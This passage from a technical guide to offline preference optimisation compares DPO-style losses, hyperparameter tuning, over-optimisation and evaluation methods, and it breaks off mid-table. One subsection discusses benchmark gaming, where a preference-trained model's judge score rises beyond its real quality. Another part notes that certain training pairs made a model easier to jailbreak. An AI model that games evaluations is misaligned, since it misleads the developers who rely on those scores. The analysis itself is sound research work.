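APO-zero suits chosen responses that are better than the model's own, and APO-down suits chosen responses that are worse. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. When the chosen responses were the model's own answers, improved by GPT-4, APO-zero raised the score on MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers, by an average of 2.9 points across 18 checkpoints. DPO lowered it by 1.7 points and APO-down by 5.2. When mostly weaker models had written the chosen responses, APO-down raised the score by 0.6 points, while DPO lowered it by 0.7 and APO-zero by 2.0.

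### Ranked lists

A judge who ranks four responses provides six pairs, and developers can simply train on those. The Plackett-Luce model instead treats the ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the whole list, then the best of the rest, and so on. For responses in ranked order with scores s₁, s₂, …, s_K,

P(ranking) = product over k of e^(s_k) / (e^(s_k) + … + e^(s_K)).

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the correct order is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. For two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Using β times each log-ratio as the score extends DPO to rankings.

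This version did no better than ordinary DPO on pairs in the experiments in *LiPO* (2024), probably because it enforces the whole order regardless of how much the responses differ in quality. A near tie therefore counts as much as a clear difference. LiPO-λ, which also uses the numerical scores, outperformed both.

*RRHF* (2023) proposed an earlier loss for ranked responses that needs no reference model. In the form that Meng and colleagues give for a pair, it is

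max(0, average log-probability of y_l − average log-probability of y_w) − λ log π(y_w|x).

The ranking term is zero once the responses are in the right order. It would therefore be zero for the 200-token and 100-token responses above, and the model would only be trained to imitate the chosen one.

### Fitting score differences

If a reward model has scored both responses, training can aim for the size of the gap as well as its direction:

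(β × margin − [score of A − score of B])².

At β = 0.1, a score gap of 2 gives a target margin of 20 and a gap of 0.5 gives a target of 5, whereas IPO sets the same target for every pair. A policy that matched every gap exactly would be π*, the RLHF optimum for those scores. Errors in the reward model's scores carry over into the targets, and doubling the scale of the scores doubles every target.

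*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to distil a reward model into the policy. *REBEL* (2024) also fits relative rewards by least squares, but collects new data between rounds, so it is not purely offline.

### A newer loss that amounts to imitation

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, propose MMPO. It gives each response a score s, which is its log-probability under the policy plus a bonus based on the reference model. The loss in their published code is

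−log(e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)) − log σ(s_w − s_l).

The first logarithm raises the probability of both responses, and the second widens the gap between them. Their sum simplifies to −s_w. With scores of −1 and −2, for example, the two parts are 0.687 and 0.313, which sum to 1. The bonus does not depend on the policy's weights, so the gradient is the same as for SFT on the chosen response. The rejected response and β have no effect.

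This explains why Najafi and Fyshe found MMPO more stable than DPO and SimPO when they varied β. They also report competitive win rates and better-preserved general abilities in models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They credit these results to implicit preference optimisation, but the algebra rules out that explanation for the loss as printed.

### What each method needs

In the table, "reference" means that the method, like DPO, uses reference log-probabilities, which developers can often compute in advance for fixed data.

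| Method | Training data | Models in memory | Situation that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Policy and reference | User ratings, test results or very unequal numbers of good and bad examples |
| SimPO | Pairs | Policy | Limited memory or a weak starting model |
| ORPO | Pairs with chosen responses worth imitating | Policy | One training stage instead of two |
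| CPO | Pairs with strong chosen responses | Policy | Translation and other tasks where both responses have similar lengths |
| APO | Pairs, and an estimate of whether chosen responses beat the model's own | Policy and reference | Chosen responses clearly better or worse than the model's own |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | Ranked lists | Policy and reference | Reliable full rankings without scores |
| LiPO-λ | Lists with numerical scores | Policy and reference | Several scored responses per prompt |
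| RRHF | Ranked responses | Policy | Ranked data and limited memory |
| Reward distillation | Responses scored by a reward model | Policy and reference | A trustworthy reward model and score gaps of varying size |
| REBEL | New scored responses each round | Policy, its previous version and a reward model | A budget for generating fresh data |
| MMPO | Pairs, though only the chosen responses affect training | Policy; the published code also uses a reference | Cases where SFT on the chosen responses would be enough |

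## Setting the strength of training

Tang and colleagues found that six losses reached similar peaks once β was tuned, so the settings can matter more than the loss. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these settings by running DPO on Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of β and learning rate. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained with the best combination scored 295 Elo points above the one trained with the worst, which means it would win about 85% of comparisons between the two. The best model would beat the SFT model it started from 73% of the time, while the worst settings left the model weaker than before DPO.

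Besides β, the strength of training depends on the learning rate, which determines the size of each update, and on the number of updates, which is the number of pairs times the number of passes (epochs), divided by the batch size. It also depends on the starting checkpoint and reference model.

### Why β values differ between recipes

The standard DPO loss sums the log-ratios of all tokens in a response. Some recipes, including Tülu 3's, divide each response's total by its number of tokens before multiplying by β. This length-normalised loss needs a much larger β.

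Suppose both responses in a pair have 500 tokens, and their total log-ratios are 5 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one.

| Version of the loss | Margin | β | β × margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Averaged | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.69 |
| Averaged | 0.04 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Averaged | 0.04 | 50 | 2 | 0.13 |

When both responses have the same length, the averaged loss is equivalent to the summed loss if its β is the summed loss's β multiplied by that length. A β of 5 in the averaged loss therefore matches 0.01 in the summed loss for 500-token responses, and 0.1 for 50-token responses. If the lengths differ, no single factor converts one β to the other, because averaging gives each token of the shorter response more weight.

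This makes published settings easy to misread. *OLMo* (2024) used a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and three passes. Geng and colleagues, who built on the Tülu 3 recipe, searched over β values of 5 and 10 with learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The β values are hard to compare without the formula, even though the second range looks at least 50 times stricter.

In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own answers to make the preference pairs. After training on them, it solved 5.06% of problems at the first attempt with a β of 0.1, and 13.56% with the best setting, which had a β of 5. SFT still did better. The paper compares this large β to the values in Tülu 3 and attributes the need for it to noisy labels. Noise is a plausible cause, but Tülu 3 is poor evidence for it because Tülu 3 averages log-probabilities over tokens, which calls for a larger β even without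 noise.

### How β and the learning rate interact

β appears twice in the DPO gradient: inside the σ factor, where it makes a pair's influence fade sooner, and in front, where it multiplies the whole update. Lowering β therefore relaxes the limit on the margin but also slows training.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, modelled the combined effect by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once β × σ(−β × margin) falls to some small threshold τ. The margin at that point is

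(1/β) × log(β/τ − 1).

If β is below 2τ, training does not start. The margin is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks above that. With τ at 0.0006, the formula predicts that training will not start at a β of 0.001, and that the margin will be about 1.5 times as large at 0.002 as at 0.01. When Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the KL divergence per token was 0.83 at a β of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, a ratio of about 1.5, which fits the prediction well.

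Those runs used plain gradient descent, but most teams use a version of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. The rescaling hides much of the effect until β is very small. At the usual values, a larger β does generally keep the model closer to the reference.

Losses from runs with different β values are hard to compare because the loss depends only on β times the margin. A margin of 20 at β = 0.01 gives the same loss as a margin of 10 at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov trained one model with each of these β values, using twice the learning rate for the model with β = 0.01. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one had about three times the KL divergence of the other, and their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points.

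Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant. This leaves the best policy unchanged and makes the loss follow the margin itself. With plain gradient descent, multiplying the old learning rate by β reproduces the original run, so the change makes tuning clearer but doesn't improve the trained model.

### When more training makes the model worse

Over-optimisation, which Tang and colleagues saw with every loss, also occurs in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised against the second model and tracked the gold model's score.

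Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in offline training on Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each method. Each run made one pass over the data, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

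With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The 1-billion-parameter model reached the highest KL divergence, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO kept the KL divergence lower than the other losses did at the same β, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline in win rate.

The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF also fitted these results. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data,

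quality = d × (a − b log d).

Quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a were 1 and b were 0.5, for example, quality would peak at a KL divergence of 7.4, and the whole gain would be gone by 55. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is much better than the evidence for this exact formula.

Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, most runs with a weak constraint performed best after a quarter of the data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising. The models had not yet seen any pair twice, so memorising repeated examples cannot explain the early decline.

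Rafailov and colleagues argue that too many different policies can minimise the loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy also does. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 meet this condition, but so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, which put nearly all the probability on C, a response that no one judged. A real dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the policy has far more room to drift towards unjudged ones.

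Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the share of training pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate. Mahadik and colleagues found the same problem with validation loss. On a scale from 0 for the best settings to 1 for the worst, the settings with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62 on conversation tests. For the smallest model, those settings were the worst of all.

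### How long to train

*Olmo 3* used a single pass of training and searched over the learning rate and the number of pairs. In a single pass, using fewer pairs is a form of early stopping, though it differs slightly from taking a checkpoint partway through a longer run because the learning rate decays fully.

There may be no stopping point that suits every ability. In the 32-billion-parameter Think model, DPO raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 75.8 to 81.9, and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 69.1 to 78.6. But the score on IFEval, which checks precise instructions such as word limits, fell from 83.9 to 80.6, well outside the test's typical variation of about 0.9 points between runs. Reinforcement learning later raised the IFEval score to 89.0, so a team that plans to use it after DPO can accept some loss in instruction following.

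Training on other datasets works better with more passes. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), three passes worked best for an 8-billion-parameter model, and a fourth lowered validation accuracy by half a point. A β of 0.1 gave 73.7% accuracy on the main test, compared with 72.9% at 0.2 and 70.1% at 0.01. The difference between 0.1 and 0.2 is too small to mean much, because the final model's accuracy varied by 0.6 points across random seeds.

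Short trial runs can reduce the computation needed for the search. Mahadik and colleagues ranked settings by their average score on 11 benchmarks after about 30% of training. The correlation between this ranking and the final one was between 0.76 and 0.90 for models of up to 8 billion parameters, and 0.63 at 14 billion. For the 4-billion-parameter model, choosing at this point would have found the settings that ranked first at the end of training, whereas copying the best settings from the 1.7-billion-parameter model would have given the worst result in the shared grid.

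The best settings also differed between datasets. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best combination for the Olmo team's pairs was the worst of the nine tested on UltraFeedback. Each combination had only one training run, so some of these reversals may be partly chance, but they are large enough to make reusing settings from another dataset risky.

### The starting checkpoint and the reference model

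Models also differ in the learning rate they need. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) tested DPO learning rates from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and found that 2 × 10⁻⁶ worked best. OLMo 2 needed much higher rates than the Tülu 3 recipe had used for Llama 3.1.

There is less evidence on how much SFT should come first. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to recognise paraphrases. Accuracy was 90.05% when DPO followed nine passes of SFT, 89.77% when it followed three, and 89.46% without any SFT. These are single runs on a task with two possible answers, where preferring the right label is almost the same as imitating it. They are weak evidence about chat models, for which Tunstall and colleagues found that skipping SFT ruined the result.

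The reference model is usually a copy of the starting checkpoint, and using a different model changes each pair's initial loss and weight. In the worked pair from the section on DPO, the policy initially gives the chosen response a log-probability 10 lower than the rejected one. With a copy as the reference, the loss starts at the usual 0.693. If the reference were another model that gave the chosen response a log-probability 5 higher than the rejected one, the initial margin would be −15. At β = 0.1, the loss would be 1.70, and the pair's weight would rise from 0.50 to 0.82.

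A stronger reference model can make training push harder on pairs where the policy and reference differ, even if the policy already ranks the two responses well. Unless a team has a reason to want this, the starting checkpoint is the safer reference. When the responses come from other models, a short round of SFT on the chosen ones before preference training can bring the checkpoint closer to the data.

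### Instella-MoE: drift from outside the loss

Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe a failure that tuning β would probably not have fixed. Their model, Instella-MoE, is a mixture of experts. In 26 of its layers, a router selects 6 of 64 small networks (experts) for each token, and two more are always active. The model therefore uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters per token.

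The team trained their SFT model on the Olmo team's pairs of strong and weak Qwen responses. Training converged, but the model became less accurate than the SFT checkpoint. The same recipe did not cause this problem in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

They suspected load balancing, which spreads tokens evenly so that every expert is used. One mechanism adjusts a bias for each expert after every update, and another adds a small penalty to the loss. Both had settings designed for earlier stages with much higher learning rates. The peak learning rate was 10⁻⁴ in SFT and only 8 × 10⁻⁸ in DPO, so the router could keep reassigning tokens while the experts barely changed.

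Liu and colleagues compared two DPO runs that were identical except for load balancing.

| Load balancing during DPO | Tokens whose top expert changed from SFT | Overlap with the SFT model's six experts |
|---|---|---|
| On | 54% | 0.42 |
| Off | 5% | 0.94 |

The final run had load balancing off, a β of 5.0 and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸. It went through three-quarters of 150,000 pairs in batches of 256, which took about 440 updates. The average over 12 benchmarks rose from 71.6 to 72.7, with gains of 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.7 on LiveCodeBench. The IFEval score fell from 81.5 to 77.1, and it had also fallen in Olmo 3, which suggests that training on this kind of pair weakens precise instruction-following.

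The comparison leaves little doubt that load balancing changed the routing, and this change is a convincing explanation for the lost accuracy. A team training a mixture-of-experts model should check its routing before attributing lost accuracy to β or the data.

### Attempts to reduce tuning

RMiPO sets a separate target margin for each pair. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, start from SimPO and replace its fixed target γ with

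γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) × e^(−max(0, Δ)).

Δ measures how much more the prompt raises the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" is likely after almost any prompt, so the prompt adds little to its log-probability. If γ_min is 0.5 and γ_max is 1.5, the target margin is 1.5 when Δ is zero or negative, 0.87 when Δ is 1 and 0.55 when Δ is 3. The target margin is therefore larger for pairs that the model cannot yet tell apart.

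On Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMiPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 49.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO. SimPER, an earlier method with no such settings to tune, scored 48.5%. RMiPO took 6.75 hours to train, DPO nearly 8 and SimPO 6.17.

RMiPO reduces tuning but does not eliminate it. Liao and colleagues argue that γ matters most because β only rescales the gradient, though they acknowledge that β must be in a reasonable range. However, β also appears inside σ in their formula, where it changes the relative weight of the pairs and therefore the solution.

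GANPO, introduced in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tries to control drift by comparing the policy's hidden states with the reference model's, rather than comparing their token probabilities. Hidden states are the internal numbers from which a model's last layer computes its predictions. Changes in token probabilities are an imperfect guide to changes in meaning. For example, "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share no words but mean much the same. Two extra networks, called discriminators, learn to tell the two models' hidden states apart on the same responses. Training adds a penalty for distinguishable hidden states to the policy's usual DPO or SimPO loss.

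Adding the penalty to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 27.8% to 29.7% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and adding it to SimPO raised the rate from 48.3% to 50.5% for Llama 3 8B. These gains are modest, and simpler discriminators brought no improvement. The stronger result is that, as the sampling temperature rose, the Gemma model trained with DPO lost its ability to follow precise instructions faster than the one trained with GANPO.

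The method requires extra computation and adds its own settings, including the penalty weight. It also ties the policy to the reference model's internal structure, so Jiang and colleagues warn that it may preserve the reference model's flaws.

### A sequence of settings to try

These steps assume a dense model of a few billion parameters and a loss that sums over tokens.

1. Make the starting checkpoint the reference model and plan one pass over the data.
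2. Try β values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 with learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. For a loss that averages over tokens, start near a β of 5 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷.
3. Test all nine runs after about 30% of training, using several measures of the behaviour that matters, and continue the best three or four.
4. If the best value is at the edge of the range, extend the range.
5. Save checkpoints at each quarter of the pass and compare them with one another and with the SFT model. If the last is the best, try more pairs or a second pass. If an early one is the best, use fewer pairs or a lower learning rate.
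6. Repeat the winning run with another random seed before relying on a small difference.

| What the team sees | Likely problem | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Margins and KL divergence stay near zero, and answers barely differ from the SFT model's | Too little training | Raise the learning rate; if β is tiny, raise that too |
| Scores are still rising at the end of the pass | Too little training | Add pairs or another pass |
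| KL divergence keeps rising while the win rate falls | Too much training | Stop earlier, then try a larger β |
| Gradients spike or answers become repetitive | Updates too large | Lower the learning rate |
| Conversation improves but another important ability declines | Too much training, or pairs that neglect that ability | Try an earlier checkpoint, then change the data |
| A mixture-of-experts model gets worse at every setting | Changed routing | Turn off load balancing |

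## Measuring the result and comparing the losses

Choosing between settings or losses requires a measure of success. The measures that are easiest to collect come from the training run itself, but they are the least informative about the trained model's answers.

### Loss, margin and KL divergence

The loss and the average margin show whether training is running properly. If the loss stays at 0.693, for example, the policy is learning nothing. But both are poor guides to quality, as the previous section showed. Mahadik and colleagues ranked their DPO runs by validation loss (the loss on pairs kept out of training) and by average benchmark score, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When Liao and colleagues varied β for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the training curves and validation results stayed similar,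 but MT-Bench scores varied sharply and some fell below the SFT model's.

The KL divergence adds information about the policy's own outputs. In Kruzhilov's experiments, models with nearly identical validation losses had very different KL divergences.

The KL divergence does not measure quality, because a policy can move the same distance towards better answers or towards rambling. It is most useful alongside a win rate. If two losses produce the same KL divergence, the one with the higher win rate has improved the answers more.

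### Ranking accuracy

Implicit-reward accuracy and ranking accuracy, both measured on held-out pairs, are easy to confuse. Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher log-ratio. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. The partly trained pair from the section on DPO, with log-probabilities of −119 for the chosen response and −113 for the rejected one, counts as correct for implicit-reward accuracy but wrong for ranking accuracy.

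*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the open models it tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On one set of human comparisons, Zephyr ranked only 42% of pairs correctly. The score is below 50% partly because people often choose the longer response, which tends to have a lower total log-probability. Ranking by the average log-probability per token instead raised Zephyr's accuracy to 54%.

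The team also calculated the accuracy of a policy that perfectly optimised the DPO or RLHF objective. For Zephyr, the median over a range of β values was 99%, or 98% with averaging. Across four models, the gap between actual and ideal accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points. The ideal figures may be too high, because they depend on the share of people who prefer each response, and a few raters who happen to agree make a preference look stronger than it is.

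Chen and colleagues followed individual pairs during DPO training to find out why accuracy was so low. In a run with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, validation loss reached its minimum when training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the progress came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order.

The size of the reference model's error determines how far the loss must fall. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability c higher than the chosen one, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the pair's loss is at or below

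−log σ(βc).

At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.313 when c = 10, 0.049 when c = 30 and 0.007 when c = 50. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, so the average loss can fall a long way while many pairs stay in the wrong order.

Low ranking accuracy does not prove that training failed, because even the ideal policy can give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Chen and colleagues do not recommend the measure as a test of quality. In their Pythia run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on test pairs kept improving.

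Implicit-reward accuracy has a similar weakness. When Najafi and Fyshe used it to choose β, the smallest value they tried, 0.01, scored highest for every model. That value constrains the model least, so choosing β this way gives little protection against over-optimisation.

### Win rates from a model judge

Researchers usually compare chat models on three benchmarks, which Meng and colleagues describe as follows.

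| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | Compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Compares each answer with an older GPT-4's |
| MT-Bench | 80 | Rates each answer from 1 to 10 |

Model judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also offers a length-controlled win rate. To calculate it, AlpacaEval 2 fits a statistical model of the judge's choices that includes the difference in length, then predicts the win rate if both answers were equally long. The adjustment can reverse the ranking of two methods. In Meng and colleagues' tests on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, CPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8% against 24.9%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (23.8% against 26.8%).

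Length control does not correct for a judge's other preferences, such as for lists or a confident tone. It can also give too little credit to a longer answer that is better because it covers more.

A second judge can reveal whether a result depends on which model judges it. Mahadik and colleagues had a Qwen model and a Gemma model independently judge answers from the same nine DPO settings. For trained models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the judges' rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its answers differed too little. Two judges can share a bias, so their agreement does not replace human comparison.

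### When a benchmark score outruns quality

Benchmark gaming means raising a score without an equal gain in quality, and it can happen even when nobody intends to cheat. A possible example is the best model from Meng and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained with SimPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.1% before SimPO to 72.4% after, higher than GPT-4 Turbo (55.0%) and Claude 3 Opus (40.5%).

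Human votes also showed an improvement, but a more modest one than the model's score, 17 points above GPT-4 Turbo's, suggested. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them, SimPO moved the Gemma model from 36th to 25th place. This made it the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

A model labelled the training pairs. If its preferences resembled those of the benchmark's judge, training would have raised the score more than the quality of the outputs. Choosing settings by their benchmark scores would widen that gap. The two rankings also used different prompts, so some of their disagreement may be unrelated to the judge.

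Human comparison is closer to what most developers want to measure, but it is slow and expensive, and the result depends on who the raters are. A sensible compromise is to use model judges when choosing settings and human raters to compare the final few candidates.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

If a model wins about half its comparisons, the standard error of its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is

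√(0.5 × 0.5 / 805) = 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 3.5 points either way. On Arena-Hard, with 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 points. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports similar errors, typically 1 to 2 points.

Small differences between models require far more prompts. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. If each model answers a separate random set of prompts, the number needed per model is

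(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 9,800.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 805 prompts per model, the smallest difference a team could detect this reliably is about 7 points. Win rates far from 50% vary less, so at around 12%, where DiscoPOP and DPO scored in the earlier comparison, about 4,100 prompts per model would be enough. That is still five times the size of the benchmark.

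Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because some prompts are easy or hard for both. Only prompts on which exactly one model beats the baseline help to separate the two. The share of such prompts, d, replaces 2 × 0.25 in the formula. The team needs about 4,900 prompts if d is 0.25 and about 2,000 if d is 0.10.

The judge can also compare the two models directly. If one model beats the baseline 52% of the time and the other 50%, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the first beats the second 52% of the time. Detecting this advantage takes about 4,900 judgements, half as many as comparing both models with the baseline on 4,900 prompts.

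These calculations cover only the choice of prompts. Scores also vary because software samples answers at random. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that the Olmo 3 team measured this variation by running 14 models three times on each benchmark. The typical standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so a 1-point change means little. LiveCodeBench was also noisy, but it has few problems and takes little compute to run, and running it ten times per model made it one of the stable tests. The batch size and the way software splits a model across processors can also change the scores of models that write long chains of reasoning.

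### Testing abilities and safety

Tests with known answers avoid the judge's biases, but each covers a narrow ability. Mahadik and colleagues compared how different benchmarks ranked the same DPO settings. Depending on model size, the average correlation was 0.47 to 0.84 between two chat benchmarks, but only −0.10 to 0.27 between two tests of specific abilities, such as maths and common sense. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for the ability tests was five times the best one for chat. A team should decide which abilities matter before it looks at the scores.

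An automatic marker may also measure the wrong thing. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 10.7% on GSM8K when the marker required a particular answer format and 62.9% when it accepted other formats. Someone who read 20 of the answers would probably notice the problem. Reading answers can also reveal repetition or a strange tone that no benchmark covers.

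Safety needs separate tests because an average score can hide a decline. For example, training on the small-model pairs that Geng and colleagues built raised average performance but made the model easier to jailbreak. A test with only plainly unsafe requests would not have revealed this. The test set also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, to show whether the model refuses too much.

Some tests are also worth keeping out of the selection process. When extending the amount of text its model could handle, *Olmo 3* used the RULER benchmark to guide development and HELMET only to evaluate the final checkpoints. The same separation suits preference training, where a team may try dozens of settings and choose the one that scores highest.

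### Eight losses with similar tuning

Most papers that propose a loss report that it beats DPO. A fair comparison must give every loss the same data, the same starting model and a similar amount of tuning. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) did this for eight losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. For most losses, they tried at least six values of β and three or four learning rates, then compared the best results.

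DPO, IPO, SimPO and the preference part of ORPO are pairwise losses, which means they depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. The other four losses, APO-zero and the less common NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are pointwise, so they also push each response's score up or down separately. ORPO and ASFT normally combine SFT with preference training in one stage, so the team moved SFT into a separate stage and added a β to both losses.

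The choice of loss made little difference on Reddit summaries. All eight 3-billion-parameter models won between 87% and 93% of comparisons with the reference summaries, while the SFT model won 36%. The differences were larger for Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback and tested on Arena-Hard.

| Loss | Type | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 2.6% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% |
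| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% |
| APO-zero | Pointwise | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% |

Each score has a confidence interval of about ±2 points, so the order within the pairwise group is uncertain. The difference between the groups is clearer. Only one of the 70 ways to choose four losses from eight gives the top four, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The same division appeared with Mistral 7B, a model from another family, on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were mixed.

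Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. A pointwise loss can keep changing the scores of all responses to a prompt even when their order is already right, whereas shifting all the scores equally does not reduce a pairwise loss. This would explain why the gap between the two kinds of loss appeared mainly at medium difficulty, since a model has spare capacity on easy tasks and too little for either kind to work well on very hard ones. However, the evidence comes mostly from small constructed experiments.

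### The case for SimPO

Meng and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict on their own loss, SimPO. They compared it with eight other preference losses in four settings, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models, and say that they tuned all the methods. For Mistral 7B after SFT on open data, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5% with SimPO and 15.1% with DPO. For Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, it was 32.1% with SimPO and 26.8% with DPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO beat SimPO with the instruction-tuned model, by 22.6% to 21.0%. The methods' MT-Bench scores were close.

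IPO's results suggest that some of the losses SimPO beat had room to improve. For Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2, IPO scored 11.8% in Meng and colleagues' tests and 24.5% in Gorbatovski and colleagues'. Both teams trained the base model on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, and then on UltraFeedback. The second team's SFT model was weaker, at 6.9% compared with 8.4%, so the starting model cannot explain the higher final score. Their best β for IPO was 0.001, which sets a target margin of 500 in their version of the loss. Tuning is therefore a likely cause, although the two recipes may also have differed in other ways.

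In Gorbatovski and colleagues' test with Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO came first on Arena-Hard even though the team tried only one learning rate for it. It also came first on Arena-Hard with Mistral 7B. SimPO may well have a small advantage on this kind of data, but the 6-point lead over DPO in the original paper is probably an overestimate.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Li ran the broadest recent comparison, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 other losses. Li ran each loss five times with different random seeds, always using preference pairs the model had generated from GSM8K training problems. The models trained with DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems on average. ORPO did best, at 53.9%, and SimPO did worst, at 38.2%.

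After correction for 19 comparisons, no loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss has a negligible effect. This goes too far, because the test may have been too weak to detect a better loss. DPO's standard deviation across seeds was 2.3 points. If another loss varied as much, its true advantage would have to exceed 5 points for five runs of each to detect it 80% of the time, whereas the paper puts this threshold at 1 point. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points could therefore easily be real, even though it was not significant.

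The reported variation across seeds is also in doubt. A software bug kept the order of the training data the same in many runs, and for 12 of the 20 losses, all five seeds ended with exactly the same loss value. This is hard to reconcile with the variation in accuracy the paper lists for every loss. Li fixed the bug and repeated the main comparison, and SimPO again came last at this size.

SimPO's supporters can object to the settings too. Li used a β of 0.1, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend 2 to 2.5. With a target of 0.5, a β of 0.1 requires the average log-probability per token to be 5 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, which makes its tokens about 150 times as likely on average. With a β of 2, the required gap is 0.25.

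The poor settings cannot fully explain the results, because SimPO scored highest with the same values on a 7-billion-parameter model. It solved 85.8% of problems, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for SFT. Much of SimPO's lead over SFT came from formatting. With the marker that accepted other answer formats, the scores would be about 80.9% for SimPO and 80.3% for SFT.

### What the loss contributes

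Gorbatovski and colleagues' results with Llama 3.1 8B allow a rough comparison of the sizes of different effects on Arena-Hard.

| Change | Win rate before | Win rate after |
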